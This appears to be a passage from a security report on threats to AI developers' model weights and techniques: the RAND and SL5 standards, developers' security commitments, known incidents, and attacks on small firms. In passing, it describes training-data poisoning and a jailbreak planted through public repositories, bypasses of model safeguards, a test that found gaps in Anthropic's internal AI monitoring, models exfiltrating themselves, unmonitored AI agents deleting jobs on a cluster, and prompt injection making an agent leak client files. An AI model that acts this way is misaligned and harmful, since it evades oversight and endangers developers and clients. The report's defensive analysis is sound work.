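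1 - 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87,

or an 87% chance of a breach. To keep the chance below 5% over the same 100 operations, the developer would need to get p down to about 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

These inputs are invented, and 100 is high for one company. The top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they also spy on ministries, armies and many other companies. With ten operations a year, the chance of a breach would be about 18% in the first year and 64% over five years. A developer should therefore estimate the chance of theft over the whole period in which its weights are worth stealing.

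The formula also assumes that the operations are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real operations may share tools, staff and information. As an extreme example, suppose every operation relies on the same hidden flaw, and there is a 2% chance that the developer's system has it. The chance that any of a hundred operations succeeds would then be only 2%, because they would all succeed or all fail. The probability of success can also change over time, falling if the developer learns from failed attacks and rising if the attackers learn faster.

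Even so, repeated attempts are a good reason for a large developer to plan for OC4. An OC5 operation may never come, but several states routinely run OC4 operations, and a state that fails can try again the next year with a new team.

### Protecting techniques as well as weights

A frontier developer can lose more than its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. They cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, but stolen techniques can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

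Techniques are also much harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and can stay on a few servers, but someone may be able to explain an important idea in a phone call. The idea can exist in code, in slides, on laptops and in the memories of everyone who worked on it.

The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. They kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier framework and added six. The new ones include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, and reading over someone's shoulder. Another is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights when an attacker triggers it.

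The experts judged several attack vectors feasible even for OC1, a single amateur with up to $1,000. These include exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, tricked employees, former employees and tampered software components. They depend mainly on the victim's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. A developer preparing for foreign spies can therefore still be vulnerable to an amateur if, for example, an engineer leaves a password in public code.

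Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let a company choose different security levels for its weights and its techniques. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2 if it believes that spies mostly want the weights. They put most emphasis on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no employee has all of it. At level 2, staff informally limit knowledge to the teams that need it. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would soon hinder researchers, because much of their work is combining ideas from different areas.

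### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first public draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories and security specialists. The draft, an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, because the group wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

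The threat model is an OC5 operation against a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a laboratory might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That assumption explains much of the design, including why the protected network has no connection to the outside world. The network can link several sites, but only over lines encrypted by at least two devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device would not expose the traffic.

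This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the systems that access the weights directly. Each enclave must be in a single building. Staff can run only tested and signed code in it, so a researcher can't just try out a few lines. Experiments that don't need the weights can run in confined environments in the wider network, where the rules are looser.

A hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave is the last defence if everything else fails. Suppose Organisation A's unreleased model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need

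2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take a little over two days. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a figure, and they note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that staff need.

The rules for buildings come from the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with shielding against radio signals. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allow windows only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them.

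Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure modelled on the US government's form. At the third level, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

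Several open questions could change the design. Companies may not be able to vet people well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned data or hidden instructions from a sophisticated attacker, so the draft calls for companies to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it and invest in research. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

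The draft leaves a problem for any developer that sells access to its models. Organisation A could keep its unreleased model on the isolated network, but it can't serve 200,000 businesses from there. Once it releases the model, it needs copies of the weights on systems that customers can reach, and those copies become the easier target. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that supporting a public service at SL5 would take more research, and suggested specialised hardware that would hold the weights and allow only limited kinds of use.

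### What SL4 and SL5 cost

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what SL5 would cost, but their requirements suggest that most of the money would go on specially built rooms, shielded racks, guards, duplicated network equipment and tamper-resistant AI chips. Existing chips don't meet all the requirements, and a buyer has to persuade the manufacturer to add the missing features before the design is final.

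Protected rooms also need many staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. Organisation A would need at least nine people at the top sensitivity level for each room it kept open around the clock, all of whom would have to pass the deepest checks.

The loss of speed may matter more to a developer than the cost of construction. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. At SL5, staff are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. A company in close competition with others could lose weeks this way, and its managers would be tempted to make exceptions.

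The change would also affect employees' private lives. For techniques at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, reviews of social media posts, compulsory holidays, and searches when people leave secure workspaces. The holidays help reveal wrongdoing that surfaces only when the person who usually does the work is away. At level 5 they add a ban on remote work and the option of living quarters on site. Some researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, so a developer could lose people whose knowledge it wanted to protect.

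The experts in the 2026 study mostly agreed that these measures were expensive and that they were needed against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks the others have never seen, but they are also used to workplaces that already operate this way.

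All of these teams expect companies to need some government help to reach the highest level, SL5. RAND thinks it will probably require assistance from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about vetting staff, since a private company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain. State laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Government cooperation might also help a company get stronger encryption devices and chips from trusted factories. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by proposing a national programme to reach it.

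Government involvement could also help with inspection. In the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its rooms meet the rules. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this would give meaningful assurance, and a commercial deadline would put that person under pressure to approve the rooms.

It makes sense for a company like Organisation A to work towards SL4 for its most valuable weights and begin the slow parts of SL5, without yet adopting SL5's daily restrictions. Talking to chip designers and choosing suitable building sites early costs much less than running a sealed laboratory. If the company waits until its models clearly need SL5, it will still have years of construction ahead when the weights are already worth stealing.

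### Where the scale fits badly

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale that combines skill, money, staff and access, and each grade has everything the grade below it has. Real attackers are often strong in some of these areas and weak in others. A small country may have excellent spies and mediocre hackers, and a rich criminal may be able to bribe an engineer but not find a zero-day. AI assistance could also raise an attacker's skill without adding staff or money. RAND accepts that the scale is a simplification and tells companies to adapt their defences when the attacker they fear doesn't match a grade. This advice is reasonable for Organisation A, which can afford its own analysts, but a regulator who writes "SL4" into a rule would lose most of this flexibility.

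RAND's treatment of insiders is more troubling, because it puts a disgruntled researcher, who might have no budget and little hacking skill, at OC3 with ten professionals and $1 million. RAND argues that the two cost about the same to defend against and that SL3 includes the measures for both. This works for a company that reaches SL3, but a company that stops at SL2 because it doesn't expect organised crime has also left its own employees out of its planning, perhaps without meaning to. Experts in the 2026 study thought that former employees could leak techniques to attackers at every grade, including OC1, which makes RAND's placement look odder. A developer should plan for insiders separately, whatever level it chooses for outsiders.

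RAND designed the 2024 levels to prevent theft, and some of the measures do little against an attacker who wants to damage a model or misuse it through an ordinary account. For example, limiting outgoing data doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in. At SL5, RAND also rules out any way of recovering lost encryption keys. This prevents thieves from exploiting a recovery process, but a saboteur who destroyed the keys could leave the company unable to read its own weights. RAND agrees that the other threats are important, but it focuses on weight theft because weights combine all the expensive inputs to a model and are easier to protect than ideas or training data. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to keep models correct and available, and they count a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider. They leave measures specific to such models for later versions.

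The greatest uncertainty comes from relying on expert judgement. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores only approximate the middle of their opinions. Almost half of the interviewees worked for frontier AI companies, which gave them first-hand knowledge but also a stake in what others would expect of those companies. RAND says it looked for real cases of each vector and discarded opinions that contradicted known attacks. It also argues that a purely empirical study would miss the most advanced operations because states keep them secret. That argument is sound, but the same secrecy makes the scores for OC4 and OC5 hard for outsiders to check.

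The lower grades are easier to test than SL5, because nobody can hire a thousand people with secret skills and give them a billion dollars to attempt a theft. For about $1 million, a developer that claims SL3 could hire ten experienced professionals for several months and ask them to steal a decoy file the size of its weights. They couldn't legally use some of the methods real criminals use, such as threatening someone's family, but a successful theft would still disprove the claim.

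## Which attackers do large developers and platforms undertake to stop, and which have got through?

Most large AI developers have published some account of how they protect their model weights, and several name the attackers they have in mind. They aim to stop criminals, but most don't promise to stop a foreign intelligence service that targets them specifically. States carried out some of the publicly known attacks, but in many of the known attacks the attacker needed little more than a valid login or a careless supplier.

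### Whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic is more specific than most of its competitors about the attackers it plans for. It applies protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set the terms until February 2026, committed the company to protecting these models' weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack widely with known techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic in particular, for example with a newly developed chain of exploits. For outside attackers, this corresponds roughly to OC3 on RAND's scale.

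The commitment to stop insiders is weaker. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic widened the group of insiders it does not undertake to stop. That group had included only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but was expanded to include any insider whom a state had recruited or coerced, and any "sophisticated" insider. "Sophisticated" here refers more to access than to skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and these are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

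Anthropic explains why in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) seemed more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The danger from automated AI research came from models that sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

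The argument about biological weapons holds only if the thief keeps the weights or passes them to a few people. If an employee posted them on a file-sharing site, anyone could get the model without safeguards, however few employees were able to leak it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. RAND's SL4 now appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. On its own, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and research into much stronger ones.

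The company's main reason is that if one developer stops to build defences while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a lead author of the new policy, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That may be true, but competitors' carelessness doesn't make thieves any less capable, so customers now have a weaker promise of protection against the same attackers.

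The industry recommendations also contain a mismatch between the goal and the level of security expected to meet it. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights wouldn't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even teams backed by "top-tier states". It wants similar assurance about insiders, including the chief executive. Yet it expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4, which isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. A treaty could lower the required security, because Anthropic ties the level to the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, and governments that joined such a regime would no longer count as threats to each other's weights.

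The scope of ASL-3 has stayed about the same in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is, Anthropic still undertakes to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those last two groups.

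In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The company has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the security measures would slow people down, and gave less attention to equally strict physical security. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

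### What the other developers and the EU code promise

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google's recommended minimum for a model with dangerous biological knowledge is lower than Anthropic's, because SL2 doesn't cover organised crime syndicates or insiders. Google's actual security may well be higher than this minimum.

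xAI (2025), in its *Risk Management Framework*, undertakes to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models, which leaves out states by implication. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft (2025) covers most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models. For models with critical risks, it says that security practices still need more work.

OpenAI and Meta are vaguer about which attackers they undertake to stop. OpenAI (2025), in its *Preparedness Framework*, lists security controls for highly capable models but doesn't commit to stopping any particular level of attacker. Meta (2025), in its *Frontier AI Framework*, promises to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Those conditions could exclude attacks by states, and also attacks by criminal gangs if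 Meta found the defence too expensive.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to write down a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers their measures are meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and it must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version sets no minimum, so a company can decide how capable an outsider or insider to plan for.

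Anthropic signed the code but still excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. A security goal that covers insiders except those who can reach the weights would lose much of its purpose, even though Anthropic could argue that the two positions are consistent because it does defend against ordinary employees.

### Attacks on record

The best documented theft was by an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centres between 2022 and 2023. According to the US Justice Department, he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Lisa Thiergart, who helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, gives the case as an example of weak security at a company with a strong reputation, and says Ding took over 500 documents (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*).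 A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had taken secrets about its Grok models.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outsider had also got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' conversations. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual and told neither the public nor the FBI.

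The clearest successful state attacks were on Microsoft, which hosts AI models for many customers, though the attackers weren't after the models. In 2023 a Chinese group forged login tokens with one of Microsoft's signing keys and read email at 22 organisations. Late that year, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which surely had more advanced methods available, got in by guessing the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor login. It then read executives' email and some source code.

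Attackers have also got in through suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker took names, email addresses and similar details of OpenAI's business users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached weights or customer data. About 50,000 people worked on human feedback through such vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them.

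Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network without having to break into anything.

Attackers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, known as distillation, without stealing the weights or breaking in. Anthropic alleges distillation campaigns that averaged some 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make another model clearly better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. At that average, about 15 accounts could collect that many. Banning accounts one at a time therefore won't help much unless the company can also make each answer less useful for training.

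Anthropic tries to do this by summarising the model's reasoning before a customer sees it. On one recent model, Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the larger model's remarks between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills than they would have from the originals, but the biology results were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately works around them. The defences may also push attackers towards stealing the weights if they can no longer learn much from the answers.

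An attacker can also change a model without entering the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. The researcher acted alone, and Banerjee and Aarne expect states, insiders and terrorist groups to be able to do worse.

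The table grades each operation roughly, from the public facts.

| Case | What the attacker took or changed | Capability needed | Did the company's stated scope cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and data centres | OC3, where RAND puts insiders; the method was simple | No; Google published its framework later, and it concerns models |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of technology from staff discussions | Probably OC2; the method isn't public | No published scope at the time |
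| Meta's Llama, 2023 | Model weights | OC1, plus authorised access | No published scope at the time |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | A key and customers' email | OC4 | No; Microsoft's later framework concerns AI models |
| Microsoft test account, 2023–24 | Executives' email and source code | OC2 to get in, though a state did it | No, for the same reason |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Contact details of OpenAI's business users | About OC2 | No; OpenAI's framework concerns models |
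| Anthropic's labelling vendors, 2026 | Use of restricted models | OC1 or OC2, plus a contractor's access | Only in part; the security standard concerns weights, which stayed safe |
| Distillation of Claude, alleged in 2026 | Millions of answers | About OC3 in scale, with little hacking | Not as theft of weights; Anthropic has separate defences |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | The model's behaviour, through its training data | OC1 | Outside any promise about theft |

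None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights by a foreign state, so the developers could have kept all their promises. Those promises would still have done little for most of the victims, because the companies wrote them mainly to prevent the theft of dangerous models. Attackers often wanted something else, such as chip designs, email or a few weeks' use of a model.

Organisation A could meet SL4 for its weights and still lose its training methods to an engineer with a notes application, or its customers' details to a supplier with poor security. It should state which attackers it undertakes to stop for each of these assets, including those it aims to protect only against weaker attackers.

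### What independent assessors could see

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

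These figures are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal from the companies. Security against theft is only one part of the score, which also covers matters like risk tolerance and board oversight. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company with excellent security but a short policy would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. Their findings are better evidence about accountability. Companies often reserve the right to act "as appropriate", and an outsider can't show that a company has broken such a promise.

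In May 2025 Thiergart estimated how secure frontier laboratories actually were. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and noted that none of it was public. Her work gave her better access than most people have, but she didn't publish evidence for any one company, and the estimate is now well over a year old. Banerjee and Aarne also say that the industry has implemented RAND's measures incompletely, but they don't give a figure for each developer.

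Reviewers can find out more when a company gives them internal access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received non-public material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Around the same time, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise tested whether a thief could copy Anthropic's model weights.

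In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It redacted caveats on six of the controls and doesn't identify which six. The redactions are understandable, since publishing weak points would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether the limit on outgoing data has an exception large enough to let a model's weights through.

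An outside reviewer could read the full version and report on it. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust hadn't asked for a review in August and thinks it should next time. Anthropic also has a roughly annual outside check, but limits it to whether the company followed its own procedures.

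### How much should unseen attacks count?

The public record leaves out some attacks. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed private for more than a year. In the signing key case, the US State Department noticed the Chinese group in its email before Microsoft did. A government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

Companies can also miss activity inside their own systems. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered one group of unmonitored AI agents on a sensitive cluster only because an agent deleted a large number of jobs. A careful thief would have avoided deleting anything and so might have gone unnoticed.

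The law doesn't fully close this gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines such incidents to include any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, which would be much more useful. Signatories of the EU code must report serious breaches to the EU's AI Office, but the public may never hear of them.

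How much the lack of reported thefts should reassure anyone depends on how often such thefts come to light. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that a state has already stolen a frontier developer's weights, and thinks the public would hear about one such theft in five. If no report has appeared, the estimate should fall only to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26.

If the public would learn of nine in ten state operations, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The starting estimate is invented, but the comparison shows why a clean record hardly reassures people who think most state operations stay secret.

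This reasoning fails if every year without a detected attack is taken as a sign of the attackers' skill, because then no evidence could lower the estimate of that skill, and a security team could use the estimate to justify any budget. The possibility of an undetected attack should raise spending only as far as a defence against it is worth the money.

Suppose Organisation A would lose $1 billion if a state stole its unreleased model. A $150 million security measure would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%, saving an expected $60 million a year and paying for itself in two and a half years. If the true chances are 1% and 0.4%, the measure would save only $6 million a year and take 25 years to pay for itself, by which time the model would be worthless. A disagreement about how likely unseen attacks are can therefore determine whether the measure is worth its cost.

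The $1 billion excludes harm to people outside the company, which could be far greater if the stolen model helped someone make a biological weapon. This potential harm seems a better reason to plan against states than the number of undetected attacks. It justifies planning even if its probability is low, and it also limits how much to spend, since a less dangerous model would justify less.

Companies could detect some of the attacks they now miss by planting fake model weights, which no employee has a legitimate reason to open. Anthropic (2026) includes this among the security controls it planned in 2024. If several developers did this and shared what they caught, they could better estimate how often someone gets close to the real weights. A very good spy might recognise the bait, so an untouched file would be little evidence that OC5 attackers had stayed out, but it would be some evidence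 that less careful attackers had.

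## Who attacks smaller organisations that use AI, and how?

Most of the attackers known to reach firms like Organisation C, the invented accountancy firm with a rented AI agent, are criminals who will take any victim. They get in through stolen passwords, fake messages and flaws in outdated software. Organisation C has no model weights for a foreign state to steal, but some small firms also face much stronger attackers, usually because of who they supply or what software they share with others.

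Datasets define "small" differently. The official British survey uses it for firms with 10 to 49 staff, the American company Verizon for any organisation with fewer than 1,000 staff, and a study of insurance claims for firms with less than $25 million in revenue. Organisation B, with 200 staff, is medium-sized in the British survey and small in Verizon's data.

### How often small firms notice an attack

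The most representative figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office. The survey covered 2,112 randomly chosen businesses between August and December 2025, leaving out sole traders and firms with no online presence. The table shows the results for the previous 12 months.

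| Size of business | Staff | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–9 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 10–49 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 50–249 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 250 or more | 69% | 48% |

The first column of percentages includes failed attempts, such as fake emails that nobody answered. The second includes only attacks that meet the official definition of a crime.

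Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages or websites to trick staff, accounts for most of both. Among businesses that noticed any attack, 88% had received phishing and 51% had noticed nothing else. Only 3% reported ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and 2% reported that outsiders had got into files or networks. About a fifth (19%) suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. Large firms report more attacks, but small firms that noticed one were about as likely to be harmed.

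Some of the difference between large and small firms may come from detection. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that organisations can report only what they have detected, so the survey may systematically underestimate attacks. One large business told interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week, a number it could hardly know without monitoring software. If 90% of the large firms that were attacked noticed, but only 60% of the small ones did, the true rates would be

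69% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 77% and 46% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 77%,

and the difference would disappear. Those detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) recorded a fall in the share of businesses with a breach or attack, from 50% to 43%, mainly because fewer micro and small firms identified phishing. This doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer attacks, since these firms may have recognised a smaller share of the phishing they received.

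### How criminals get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on incidents that somebody investigated or reported. It covers November 2024 to October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It counts an incident as a breach only when data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Of more than 22,000 breaches, 7,152 were at organisations known to have fewer than 1,000 staff.

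Attackers got into those smaller organisations by exploiting a software flaw in 26% of cases, using stolen credentials in 13% and phishing in 9%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives 31%, 13% and 16% for organisations of all sizes, so the routes are broadly similar. Phishing is far less prominent in these figures than in the British survey because most phishing messages fail and so don't count as breaches.

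Ransomware gangs seem to choose small victims mostly by their weaknesses. Verizon describes many of these attacks as opportunistic and links them to leaked passwords (38%) or unpatched flaws in devices at the edge of the network (29%). In RAND's terms, such an attack is often closer to OC2 than OC3, even if an experienced gang carries it out, because the gang spends little time on any one victim. Criminals also use AI to help with these attacks, so far mostly for existing techniques.

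Verizon's data may not support its conclusion that ransomware hits small organisations disproportionately. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew had fewer than 1,000 staff, but firms with fewer than 50 staff alone make up 97% of British businesses, by the count DSIT uses. If other countries are similar, the 96% share doesn't show that a small firm is more likely to be hit than a large one.

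A comparison of breaches gives better support for Verizon's conclusion. In the previous year's data, ransomware was involved in 88% of breaches at small organisations and 39% at larger ones, according to Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025). These figures are shares of recorded breaches, so they don't measure how likely a firm is to be hit by ransomware. In the British survey, about 1% of all businesses had experienced it in the past year.

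Where Verizon knew the motive for a breach at a small organisation, it was financial in 100% of cases, after rounding. Across organisations of all sizes, espionage was a motive in 13% of cases. These figures do not prove that spies ignore small firms.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a case enters the dataset only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and a detailed enough record reaches a contributor. A ransomware gang demands money from its victims, so even a firm with no security staff finds out, but a spy who copies the files of a twelve-person firm sends no such message. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because there are so many samples of it. It also explains that investigators often record stolen data as "internal" when they can't tell what the attackers took, and 97% of the small-firm breaches have that label. The figures support the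 view that criminals cause nearly all the breaches small firms discover, but they can't show how many firms have been spied on without knowing it.

### What the attacks cost

In DSIT's survey of British businesses, the median cost of a business's most disruptive attack of the year was £0, and 72% of affected businesses needed no time to recover. The most expensive 5% of cases cost at least £4,000 for micro and small firms and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones. These are the firms' own estimates, and DSIT cautions that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents poorly.

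Insurance claims cover the more serious cases. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses 69,683 American cyber-insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with under $25 million in revenue and $283,000 for those with over $250 million. The $38,000 median is compatible with DSIT's median of £0 for small firms, because DSIT includes every fake email, whereas the insurers' figures leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to exceed the deductible, the part the customer pays.

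Large companies lose more money, but small ones can lose a larger share of their revenue. Small firms lost at least 3% of their annual revenue in the worst 10% of cases, and over 7% in the worst 2.5%. Larger firms' losses stayed within 2% even in the worst 2.5% of cases. If Organisation C had revenue of $1.5 million, a 3% loss would be $45,000, equal to seven and a half years of its security spending.

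These loss figures are minimums because the claims leave out damage to reputation and anything the policy didn't cover. Where a loss exceeded the policy's limit, they include only the amount up to that limit.

The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, found that the size of claims stayed stable among small and medium firms but rose sharply among large ones. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reported that the average claim for American businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025. Claims have become more frequent since 2022 among both small and large customers. These figures cover only firms that Chubb insures, which may have better security than other firms because insurers can reject applicants with poor security or charge them more.

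### Attacks through AI systems

There is much less evidence about attacks on deployers' AI systems than about attacks on their email and passwords. DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of this group had any security practices for AI risks. But DSIT's list of attack types doesn't include prompt injection or the theft of a key to an AI service.

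If prompt injection made Organisation C's agent leak a client's file, C might report the incident as phishing or unauthorised access, or might never notice it. So although only 4% of affected businesses in the survey reported "other" attacks, this doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. Researchers could estimate its frequency better by asking businesses whether an AI tool had ever sent, changed or deleted something without being asked, but only firms that check their agents' logs could answer reliably.

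Attackers do steal access to AI services outside laboratories, as the case of Anthropic's data-labelling vendors showed. A thief with a deployer's API key could run up the deployer's bill, and might read its prompts and files if the account stores them. Credentials were among the data stolen in 31% of the small-firm breaches Verizon counted, but that figure doesn't separate keys to AI services from ordinary passwords.

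A firm that runs a model on its own servers can also expose it by mistake. If an engineer at Organisation B left a model server open to the internet without a login, outsiders could use it without exploiting a software flaw. Criminals already search for other kinds of poorly protected machines, so they would probably find this one too. Published accounts of how attackers get into small firms don't separate model servers from other machines.

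Attackers can also use an AI product's connections to other systems without manipulating the model. In August 2025 a criminal group called ShinyHunters used stolen access tokens from Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their sales websites, to get into customer databases. These tokens let one program into another without a password. Verizon names Google among the victims, along with Zscaler and Cisco, which both sell security products. In November the group breached Gainsight, another supplier, and reached 285 more of these databases. Prompt injection defences would not have helped, because the attackers could use the access that customers had already granted to the suppliers.

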